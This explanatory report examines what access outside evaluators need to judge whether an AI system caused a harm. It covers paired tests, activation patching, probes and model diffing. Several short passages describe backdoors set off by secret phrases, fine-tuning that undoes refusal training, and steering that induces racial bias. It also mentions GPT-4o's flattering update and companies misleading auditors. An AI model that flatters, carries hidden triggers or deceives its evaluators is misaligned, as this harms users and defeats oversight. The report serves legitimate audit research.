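# What access external evaluators need to assess an AI system's causal role in harm

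## What it means for an AI system to cause harm, and the four kinds of access

When a person comes to harm after an AI system has advised them, assessed them or acted for them, external evaluators may have to find out whether the system contributed. These are people or organizations that do not work for the system's developer, such as auditors, academic researchers, incident investigators and court experts. The system's causal role is the difference that it, or some part of it, made to whether the harm occurred or how bad it was. How much evaluators can establish about that role depends on their access. Some can only type questions into the finished product, as any customer can. Others can examine the model's internal workings or read the company's records of how it built and ran the system.

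One medical case illustrates most of the difficulties in determining whether an AI system caused harm. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, while the top of the normal range is 7.3. For three months he had been replacing table salt with sodium bromide he bought online. According to his physicians' report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he did this after consulting OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, where he had read that bromide can replace chloride.

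The physicians never saw the conversation. From the dates, they guessed that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition. That response concerns responsibility and does not help establish whether ChatGPT caused the harm.

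### The causal questions

The evidence that ChatGPT produced the output is the recollection of a man recovering from psychosis. The physicians' own query shows that one version could give such an answer, but not that he got that answer or that his came without a warning, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user typed earlier in the conversation.

Even if it did, the output may have changed nothing. The man had studied nutrition in college, had read about the dangers of salt, and had decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride. He seems to have used the chatbot when he was working out how to do it. Without the chatbot, he might have found bromide through a search engine the same afternoon.

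If the output did matter, an evaluator can ask which part of the system it came from. A chatbot is a model plus the software around it. The developer trains the model on a large body of text, the training data, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The company usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The software may also fetch documents or web pages and paste them in (retrieved text), and it may let the model use tools such as a search engine or a payment service. The bromide swap could have come from a chemistry text in the training data. An instruction to keep answers short could have led the model to leave out a warning to the man. An evaluator who sees only the reply cannot tell these explanations apart.

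One patient's case cannot show whether ChatGPT raises the rate of such poisonings across its users. Other people may have asked it about bromide and learned that it is toxic, in which case ChatGPT could have caused this man's poisoning and still have lowered the total number.

### The but-for test

Anglo-American courts mostly decide whether an act was a cause in fact by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test in both criminal law and the law of injuries. The test requires a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different.

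Whether an AI system caused a harm depends on the alternative it is compared with. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, gives the example of drug trials, where comparing a new drug with a placebo measures one effect and comparing it with an established drug measures another. In the bromide case, the evaluator could compare the chatbot with no chatbot at all, or with the same chatbot plus a warning. The man was determined and had an internet connection, so he might well have poisoned himself without a chatbot, but he might have stopped if the chatbot had asked why he wanted to know. Both comparisons are legitimate and they can give opposite answers, so a finding that "the system caused the harm" is incomplete until the evaluator names the alternative.

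The but-for test is also known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose a chatbot and an online forum give a user the same dangerous advice on the same evening, and either would have been enough to lead to harm. Removing only one would not prevent the harm, so the test wrongly counts neither as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that courts hold two wrongdoers liable where each one's act would have sufficed alone. Harms that need two causes together are more common and are easier for the test to handle. If a harm needed both a passage in the training data and a careless system prompt, removing either would have prevented it, so both are but-for causes. Shares of causal responsibility therefore need not add up to 100 percent, and finding one faulty part does not rule out the others as causes.

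### From many users to one

Höfler says an exposure has an effect on a person if the outcome with it differs from the outcome without it. Only one of these outcomes ever happens. Physical evidence sometimes helps, as in Höfler's example of a bullet that investigators can match to a gun. A conversation record can similarly link words to a chatbot, but it cannot show what the reader would have done without them.

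Researchers therefore compare groups. If users and non-users are alike in everything else that affects their risk of harm, the difference in their rates of harm estimates the system's average effect. This comparison addresses what lawyers call general causation, which is whether the exposure can injure anyone. Specific causation is whether it injured a particular person. *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues) notes that a plaintiff in a toxic-exposure case has to prove both. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for judges, explains that epidemiology addresses general causation.

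The usual bridge from the group to the individual is the probability of causation, the chance that someone who was exposed and came to harm would have escaped it without the exposure:

PC = (P(harm | exposed) − P(harm | unexposed)) / P(harm | exposed)

Suppose that 6 in 10,000 users of a chatbot suffer some injury in a year, while 4 in 10,000 comparable non-users do. The formula gives (6 − 4) / 6, or one third. Four of the six users would have been injured anyway, but we cannot tell which four from the rates, so the chance that any one of the six would have avoided the injury without the chatbot is one in three.

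Civil courts generally ask whether causation is more likely than not. The formula can be rewritten as 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the exposed rate divided by the unexposed rate. With 8 injuries against 4, the result is exactly one half, and a ninth injury would raise it above that. This is why a doubled risk serves as a threshold in litigation. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, gives the example of smoking, where a relative risk of 20 puts the probability that smoking caused a given smoker's lung cancer at 95 percent or more.

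The formula may give only a minimum for the probability. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) sets out the two assumptions under which it gives the actual probability.

One is that there is no confounding, meaning that no other factor that affects the harm differs between users and non-users. If people with risky diets are the ones who ask chatbots about diet, their diets may explain the whole gap between 6 and 4. Confounding can also hide an effect. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of 1,000 patients on the drug die and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the formula gives only 12.5 percent. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. At the trial's drug-free death rate, one would expect 28 deaths among those 2,000 patients if nobody took the drug. The 28 deaths among non-users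 already account for that number, so both deaths among users are extra, and the probability that the drug caused them is 100 percent. The trial alone did not reveal this because terminal patients avoid the drug when they can choose. The numbers are contrived, as the paper admits, but they show that an experiment and data on ordinary use can together establish what neither establishes alone.

The other assumption is that the exposure never prevents the harm in anyone. For a chatbot that seems doubtful, since the same product that misleads one user may send another to a doctor. In the example with rates of 6 and 4 in 10,000, the chatbot might save three of the four people who would otherwise have been injured, and injure five who would have been fine. The rate among users is still 6 in 10,000, but the chatbot caused five of the six cases. Without the no-prevention assumption, one third is only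 a lower bound on the share of cases the chatbot caused, and the upper bound is 1. A relative risk above two, if free of confounding, supports a finding of causation, but as Broadbent stresses, one below two does not show that causation was unlikely.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can bring different replies, and whether a user comes to harm may not be settled until it happens. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, studied outcomes that stay random even with every cause held fixed. For these outcomes, the classic formula gives only a lower bound on the probability of causation, even if the exposure never lowers anyone's risk. With the earlier figures of 6 and 4 and no confounding, their bounds allow a probability anywhere from one third to above 99.9 percent. The upper bound is so high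 mostly because the injury is rare. If everyone runs the same tiny random risk, an injured user's year replayed without the chatbot would almost certainly pass without injury, even if the chatbot added no risk at all, so a high figure of this kind is weak grounds for blaming anybody.

### What an evaluator might look at

The same but-for reasoning applies to the parts of a system. To learn whether the system prompt mattered, an evaluator can rerun the model from the recorded situation with a different system prompt and see whether the behaviour recurs. This method, called replay, requires the ability to run the model and a record of the original situation.

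The weights stay the same across conversations until the developer updates the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing an input, and they differ with every input. Logs are stored records of what the system received, produced and did while in use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence by how fast it decays. Activations are lost first, because the processor may overwrite them within a single request. The full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved passages, usually disappears with the request unless the operator saved it. Logs survive if someone had switched logging on. Weights and training data last longest, but the developer generally holds them, out of reach of whoever noticed the harm. An evaluator who has the weights and the exact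 input can recompute lost activations, at least approximately, but not missing logs.

### The kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds.

Black-box access allows an evaluator only to send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. The physicians in the bromide case had this access, though perhaps to the wrong version. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as token probabilities (how likely the model rates each candidate for the next word or piece of a word) or some activations. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would change the result), and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the system was made and used,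 such as training data, code, change records, internal test results and deployment logs.

The paper classes de facto white-box access as a very permissive form of grey-box access. The evaluator can run any analysis on the model's internals but cannot copy the weights, for instance because the analysis runs on the developer's own machines. The table condenses the paper's list of what each kind of access allows. An attack here is an input designed to make the system fail.

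| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by gradients | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Tracing the model's internal computation | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
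| Examining training data, methods and source code | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes | no |

The grey-box column uses token probabilities as its example; an evaluator who also gets some activations could do a little more. Outside-the-box access, unlike the other kinds, can let an evaluator read every document a company holds without being able to query the model. Finding out which text a model learned from when it came to treat bromide as a substitute for chloride would probably require both the weights and the training data. The table doesn't include the injury rates among users and comparable non-users (the 6 and the 4 in the earlier example). These are facts about people, and hospitals, insurers or the users themselves hold much of the data.

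Other papers use these terms differently. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, white-box access includes the training data and the pipeline that produced the model, while grey-box access covers deployment logs, system prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use, but not the model's weights. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, include the weights, the training procedure and the source code in white-box access, but typically not the training data. A "white-box audit" might therefore have covered the training data, the code without the data, or only the model. The rest of this report uses Casper and colleagues' definitions, so logs, code and training data all count as outside-the-box.

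A running example in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's paper shows the difference. A financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm, which they call a grey-box investigator, has prompts, logs and tool records. It can show that a suspicious entry in the document store does not reproduce the steering by itself, but it cannot inspect the model's internals. In Casper and colleagues' terms, it has black-box access and part of the outside-the-box records. The model's provider, which has the weights and the fine-tuning data, traces the steering to poisoned training examples. A regulator who sees only outputs can show that the assistant steers clients systematically, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the inputs the firm gave it.

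## The case for testing the system from outside

Even without code, training data or logs, the regulator in the financial-fraud example could show that the assistant was steering clients. Some researchers and companies think external evaluators should start with such tests, and that for many questions they need little else.

### The argument

An evaluator who can choose a system's inputs can run experiments on it. A researcher can never observe the same person both with and without an exposure, but an evaluator can submit a job application to a screening program, change only the applicant's name, and submit it again. Because the rest of the application stays the same, differences in applicants' qualifications cannot explain a gap in the scores.

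Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because it yields evidence about the system that people use. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. Training data alone doesn't provide this evidence, because developers can build models from the same data that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the learning algorithm and other choices. An auditor who finds few women in the data has reason to suspect a problem, but still has to test the model to learn whether it treats women worse.

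They also list practical advantages of outside testing. The company does not have to hand over trade secrets or personal data. The auditor can try situations that have not yet come up, including before release. The same test works on a competitor's model or next year's version, as long as the input and output formats stay the same. Software can also be tested repeatedly, whereas auditing human recruiters in the same way would mean gathering them, giving them stacks of applications and trusting them to decide as they normally would.

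Google went further in a 2021 submission on the draft EU AI Act, saying there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues, who quote the submission, call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had an obvious interest in keeping its code private, and the industry still wants this. In *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asks the EU to remove source code access provisions. Google's argument may still be right, since a trained model's behaviour depends heavily on its weights, which are not in the source code. But Google compared testing only with reading code, so its argument has no bearing on whether evaluators also need weights, training data or logs.

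Cen and Alur make a weaker claim. They think black-box access is necessary but not always sufficient, and that any further access should depend on the question the auditor is trying to answer. Their main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit comparing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law concerns outcomes rather than how the tool reaches them. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access once the auditor knows what the applicant pool looks like.

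### How a paired test works

Paired testing is older than AI. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes how associations use it to test nightclubs, in which several people who differ only in, say, skin colour try to get past the same bouncer. Evaluators could use the same procedure on a model that screens résumés.

1. The evaluator writes two résumés that are identical except for one attribute, such as a first name typical of men or of women.
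2. The evaluator submits each version many times, because the model's answers may vary. The two versions alternate over the same period, so that a change to the system affects both.
3. The evaluator compares how often each version gets an interview recommendation, and works out whether chance could explain the gap.

Suppose the man's version gets a recommendation in 520 of 1,000 submissions and the woman's in 460 of 1,000. A standard test for the difference between two rates is

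Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates (0.52 and 0.46), p is the rate over all submissions (0.49), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of submissions. Here Z is about 2.7. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a value beyond 2.58 in either direction only about once in 100 tests. With 100 submissions of each version and the same two rates, Z would be about 0.85, which chance could easily produce.

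Running one résumé a thousand times only shows how the model treats that résumé, so a serious test uses many different pairs. The evaluator also has to consider what else each change signals, because a first name can suggest age or social class as well as sex, and the model may be reacting to those.

The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes a system complies with the law until the evidence shows otherwise, a company gains by releasing as little data as possible. Reversing the presumption gives the company a reason to share data. Under either rule, a test that finds no significant gap does not prove that there is none.

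### Error rates in face analysis

One well-known outside audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), compared groups rather than matched pairs. It tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold them through APIs, interfaces that let a customer's software send requests to a company's system. The companies' documentation did not identify the training data.

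The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the researchers then split into lighter and darker. Overall, the products were right for 87.9 to 93.7 percent of the faces. The error rates by group were far apart:

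| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A true paired test would have altered the skin tone in a single photograph. Here the groups contained different people, so the photographs might also have differed in other ways. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had comparable resolution and showed 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8 and 36.0 percent, and no product's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 1.6 percent.

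That makes picture quality a poor explanation for most of the gap, but does not show what inside the products causes it. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, but they had no way to check this.

### Separating Facebook's part from the advertiser's

If an employer advertises a job on Facebook and mostly men see the ad, several things could be responsible. The employer may have targeted men. Other advertisers may have outbid the employer for women's attention. Men may have clicked more, or Facebook's software may have predicted that men would be more interested. Ali, Korolova and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), using tools available to any advertiser and spending more than $8,500 on ads.

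They first tested the effect of competition between advertisers by running the same ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. They found that budget alone changed who saw the ad. Men made up over 55 percent of the audience at very low budgets and under 45 percent at high ones, probably because women cost more to reach. In later experiments, they gave all the ads in a comparison the same budget and audience and ran them at the same time, so that each faced the same competition.

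With all that held constant, a bodybuilding ad went to an audience that was more than 75 percent male, and a cosmetics ad went to one that was more than 90 percent female. The picture accounted for most of the difference. The skew was present from the start, before users had much chance to react. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

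To rule out users' reactions more firmly, they made the pictures 98 percent transparent, so that users saw a white square but the file still contained the image. When every adult user in the United States was eligible to see the ads, those with invisible pictures stereotypically of interest to men reached an audience that was 58 percent men, compared with 44 percent for pictures stereotypically of interest to women. Users could not see the difference between the pictures, so an automated image classifier at Facebook is by far the most likely explanation for the gap.

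The researchers then ran realistic ads for eleven kinds of job. Ads for lumber work reached an audience over 90 percent male and over 70 percent white, while ads for janitors reached one over 65 percent female and over 75 percent Black. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers inferred it from location. Using North Carolina's public voter records, they uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They ran each housing ad a second time with the regions reversed, in case people in different regions wanted different homes. The audience was 51 percent Black for some housing ads and over 72 percent Black for others.

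I find this the best argument for outside testing, because it answered a disputed causal question.

The company had responded to a housing-discrimination suit by saying that the US government had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues showed that the system skewed delivery even when the advertiser had targeted everyone alike. But their results covered only their own ads, and they could not tell which features of an ad the system had responded to.

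Outside tests can also check whether a remedy works. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads and changed how it delivers them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the new system with real ads. The system reduced the disparities but raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached.

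### Chatbots and their APIs

Outside tests of a chatbot may not measure the system people use. Evaluators often test language models through an API, because a program can send thousands of questions that way, while most of the public uses an app or website. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that API results do not reliably predict how chatbots perform in those interfaces. The researchers could not reproduce the chatbots' behaviour using the APIs' settings.

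The likely reason is the software between the model and the user's screen. That software may choose which model answers, fetch documents, personalize the reply or edit it afterwards. An evaluator who wants to know what users received has to test the product itself, which is slower and harder to reproduce than testing the model directly.

### Rare failures

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 typical conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of that result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. But a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day could have a rate just under that and still fail nearly 10,000 times daily.

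If n test conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To bring that limit down to one failure a day, the evaluator would need 30 million conversations without a failure. Even that assumes the test conversations resemble real ones. Someone may have trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase (a backdoor), which ordinary questions would almost never include. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

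Evaluators can also choose their queries deliberately instead of at random. Cen and Alur suggest basing each query on the earlier answers, which makes a violation easier to detect. Investigating a known harm is also much easier than certifying a product as safe. If the bromide patient's conversation had survived, evaluators would have known where to look. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary conversations might occur in one of every three reruns of that one. But a targeted search that finds nothing does not support the 3/n limit, because its queries are not a random sample of use.

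### Updates and special treatment for auditors

A company can change its system without telling anyone. The *Gender Shades* figures describe three products as of April and May 2017 and may not have held a year later. Since a black-box test does not depend on how the model works, evaluators can repeat it every week and notice when the results change, but they usually cannot tell whether the company changed the model, its instructions or something else. They also cannot test a version the company has withdrawn, and they need the company's records to tie a finding to a particular version.

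A dishonest company could also mislead the people checking it. Le Merrer and Trédan studied how it could do this with explanations, using the example of a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and then gives a more acceptable reason. A lender's software could similarly make a discriminatory decision about an applicant, construct a second rule that uses only legitimate factors but gives the same answer for that applicant, and present that rule as the explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that an applicant with a single explanation cannot detect this. Someone who collected many explanations might find contradictions, but the chance was low in practical settings.

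Paired testing avoids this trick because it doesn't rely on explanations. If the bouncer admits the white tester and rejects the Black one, his stated reasons don't matter. The test fails only if the company recognizes the testers and changes its decisions about them.

Auditors usually guard against manipulated results by looking like ordinary users. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing the answers from a company's official audit API with what its public website displays. Auditors can rotate their network addresses and imitate normal browsing to be harder to spot. The method still assumes that the company does not manipulate the public site to mislead the auditor. Disguise can also bring legal trouble. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that automated accounts posing as users often violate a platform's terms of service.

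A mismatch does not prove deception either. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (2021) notes that search APIs sometimes return different results from the web pages, and that search results are volatile anyway. With chatbots, the software around the model could cause a mismatch without anyone intending to fool an auditor.

### Causes inside the system, and past harms

Black-box access does not let an evaluator study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. The experiment with invisible pictures shows that evaluators can sometimes get around this limit with a clever design, but Ali and colleagues were partly lucky. Under a different campaign setting, Facebook's software increased the contrast of the pictures, which made them visible to users and would have ruined the experiment. Evaluators of another system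 may not be able to run a similar test. With a chatbot, they can often write their own system prompt through the API and see how the model's behaviour changes. But they cannot replace the company's undisclosed prompt in the app, so they cannot tell whether that prompt caused the harm.

Past harms are harder still to assess. Cen and Alur acknowledge that an audit built as a hypothesis test would not necessarily reveal whether a system erred in a specific instance, and that black-box results do not show what the developer intended. The experiments make it plausible that Facebook's software kept ads for lumber jobs from women looking for that work, but they cannot establish that a particular woman who never saw the ad would have seen it under neutral delivery, let alone that she would have got the job.

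In the bromide case, an evaluator with the full conversation and the right version of ChatGPT could find out which wording led the model to mention bromide, and how often it replied without a warning. The evaluator would still not know why the model offered bromide as a substitute, or whether the man would have bought it anyway.

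## The case for opening the model

Two chatbots could give the same bad advice about bromide for different reasons. One might have wrongly learned that bromide is a safe replacement for salt. The other might associate bromide with poisoning but leave out the warning because its developer trained it to keep answers short. The first would probably repeat the mistake whenever someone asked about salt substitutes, while the second might also leave out warnings about drugs and solvents. An evaluator cannot tell from the reply alone which chatbot the user had.

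Casper and colleagues argue that external evaluators need white-box access partly because studying a model's internals can show what caused a failure, and therefore where else it is likely to occur, whereas outside tests can only show that the failure exists by finding an input that produces it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and worked on the paper with them, wants evaluators to establish why a system behaves as it does as well as how it behaves. It considers good behaviour more reassuring when evaluators also know that the model arrived at it in a sound way.

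### Explanations without internal access

Evaluators with black-box access can try to explain an output, usually by changing parts of the input. They might report that a lending model would have approved an application if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. This can be true but misleading, because a different postcode might also have reversed the decision, and the model might have relied mostly on the postcode. Casper and colleagues say that many explanations of this kind do not reliably identify which features of the input caused the output. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes court disputes in which many explanations could fit the same outputs but only some would bear on liability.

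Asking a model for its reasons doesn't establish why it made a decision. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not match the computation that produced the decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many plausible stories can rationalize any behaviour after the fact.

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers may be more informative. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined a hiring test in which the candidate was either a Black woman or a white man. Across eight résumés, the models' written reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the effect of ethnicity and gender on the decision. This regression estimate was statistically significant for only five of the résumés. Even if the estimate is right, a reader could easily miss the bias, because a sentence calling a candidate overqualified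 mentions neither ethnicity nor gender.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for treating a model's statements about itself as evidence. Researchers would need access to the model's internals to meet it, because they would have to identify an internal state independently of those statements and then change that state while keeping the prompt fixed.

### Probes and gradients

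A language model processes text in a series of layers, each computing new activations from the previous layer's. An evaluator can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as a loan applicant's sex. If the probe predicts correctly on new applications, the activations contain that information.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internals whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. In practice, a classifier can also fail because it is too simple or because the evaluator looked at the wrong layer.

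A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, asked the open model Mistral-7B to predict how different demographic groups answer survey questions. A probe on one small component came 21 to 31 percent closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers did. But replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved those answers by less than 2 percent of their error. Similarly, a probe that found applicants' race inside a lending model would show only that the model could discriminate.

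Gradient attribution estimates how much each part of the input mattered. One simple version multiplies each number in the input by its gradient:

attribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the model's score and xᵢ is one of the input numbers. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the inputs, so the method takes little compute. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change. Suppose a lending model's score rises with income up to $80,000 and then stays flat. For someone earning $120,000, the gradient is zero and the method attributes none of the approval to income, although the model might have rejected the same person if they earned $30,000.

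Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that they are accurate. Xie (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared several methods on GPT-2 Small, an old language model, using the task of judging whether text was positive or negative. The methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the effects Xie measured by changing the model's internals directly.

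### Swapping one activation in a loan model

In activation patching, the evaluator runs the model on one input, saves an activation, and inserts it while the model processes a slightly different input.

Suppose a bank's model answers "approve" or "deny". Two applications give the same income, debts and credit history, but one says the applicant is a man and the other says the applicant is a woman. The evaluator subtracts the model's raw score for "deny" from its raw score for "approve", so a positive result means approval.

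| Application | Activation in the chosen component | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's | Man's | +0.8 | Approve |
| Woman's | Woman's | −0.4 | Deny |
| Woman's | Man's | +0.5 | Approve |
| Man's | Woman's | +0.2 | Approve |

The unaltered runs are an ordinary paired test and show a gap of 1.2. When the evaluator inserts the man's activation into the woman's run, her score rises by 0.9, which closes 75 percent of the gap:

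(0.5 − (−0.4)) / (0.8 − (−0.4)) = 0.75

This intervention is a but-for test on a part of the model. If that component had responded to the woman's application as it does to the man's, the model would have approved hers. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that researchers can repeat a model's computation at will, with and without the intervention.

The reverse swap lowers the man's score by 0.6 and leaves him approved. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Inserting the man's activation into the woman's run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the approval, while inserting hers into his run tests whether his activation was necessary to keep it. In this example, the man's activation was sufficient but not necessary, presumably because other components also carry information about sex.

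If two components could each produce the approval alone, disabling either one would not change the outcome. The but-for test fails in the same way when a chatbot and a forum give someone the same dangerous advice. Language models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which, after one component was disabled, others made up for about 70 percent of its contribution.

Ablation, which replaces an activation with zeros or its average value, is a cruder test than patching. It removes everything the activation carried, which might include the applicant's credit history, while patching changes only what differs between the two applications. Where the evaluator patches also matters. Swapping everything in the last layer would give the woman's application the man's decision without showing how the model reached it, so researchers usually repeat the experiment across many layers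 and components.

Some attributes are easier to locate in a model than others. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used patching to change the gender or race of patients in case descriptions that a model wrote. Information about gender was concentrated in a small part of the model. For race, patching a single layer had less effect and patching neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race was more spread out.

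### Equal approvals, unequal internals

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied mortgage decisions by Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13 percent of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27 percent of those with white-associated names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, and these favored each group about equally often, so the model would have passed a black-box audit.

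The researchers then used a method called steering. They calculated the average difference between the activations for the two sets of names, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the activations for individual applications. In some middle layers, multiplying by 40 turned almost all of 32 approvals for white-associated names into denials. When they took the difference from a late layer and added it in a middle one, multiplying it by 10 was enough to reverse all 32. Differences between names associated with the same race had much less effect, so a change of name alone does not explain the results.

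Steering applications with Black-associated names the other way changed few decisions. In another model, Qwen2.5, decisions on applications with Black-associated names were the easier ones to reverse. In a third, Llama 3.1, steering made the output incoherent before it reliably reversed decisions.

The study supports Casper and colleagues' claim that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination and still contain undesirable associations, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause of any actual denial. At its normal size, the internal difference left approval rates practically equal, so a rejected Black applicant could not use the steering result to show that race caused the denial. The study does suggest that a later change to the model could make the association affect approvals, which is a reason to test again after an update.

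### Hidden abilities and changes between versions

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests without removing the knowledge it would need to fulfil them. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo this training almost entirely. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can therefore check whether it still has an ability the developer says was removed.

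It is difficult to tell whether fine-tuning has recovered an ability or taught a new one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites research indicating that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities, but evaluators can't always assume this. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma a consistent racial bias by training 5,888 parameters in a 12-billion-parameter model. But they rewarded the model for rejecting applicants with Black-associated names, so their result shows how easily someone could introduce the bias, not that the model already had it. A better test would fine-tune the model on some examples and ask about facts that those examples don't contain. It would also give the same training to a comparable model that never had the ability, to see whether that model learns as quickly.

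When a harm begins after an update, the evaluator can compare the two versions of the model. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives billions of small differences, which show where the model changed but not what the changes do. Researchers usually run the same text through both versions and compare the activations, a method called model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that this can reveal changes nobody thought to test for. It suggests that model diffing could have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release, though this is hypothetical.

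*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested model diffing on ten small models that researchers had deliberately given some peculiarity, such as belief in a false fact. Its method and some simpler ones reliably found the internal patterns that caused the new behaviour. An ordinary commercial update changes many things at once and would probably be harder to analyse.

Evaluators can also move parts of one version of a model into another. To study how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, *Represented but misread* inserted activations from one stage of training into a model from another, and found that later training changed how the models read out what they already represented. *Weight Patching* (2026) intervenes on the weights instead, because finding an important activation in a component does not show that the component stores the ability.

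Comparing versions of a model from different stages of development can show which stage introduced a harm. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black job candidates and penalized disabled ones. It traced the pattern to alignment, the training meant to make models follow human preferences. Alignment had shifted the models' internal representation of disability toward lower odds of hiring. An outside evaluator can make this kind of comparison only if the company has kept the earlier version and will share it.

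### What grey-box access adds

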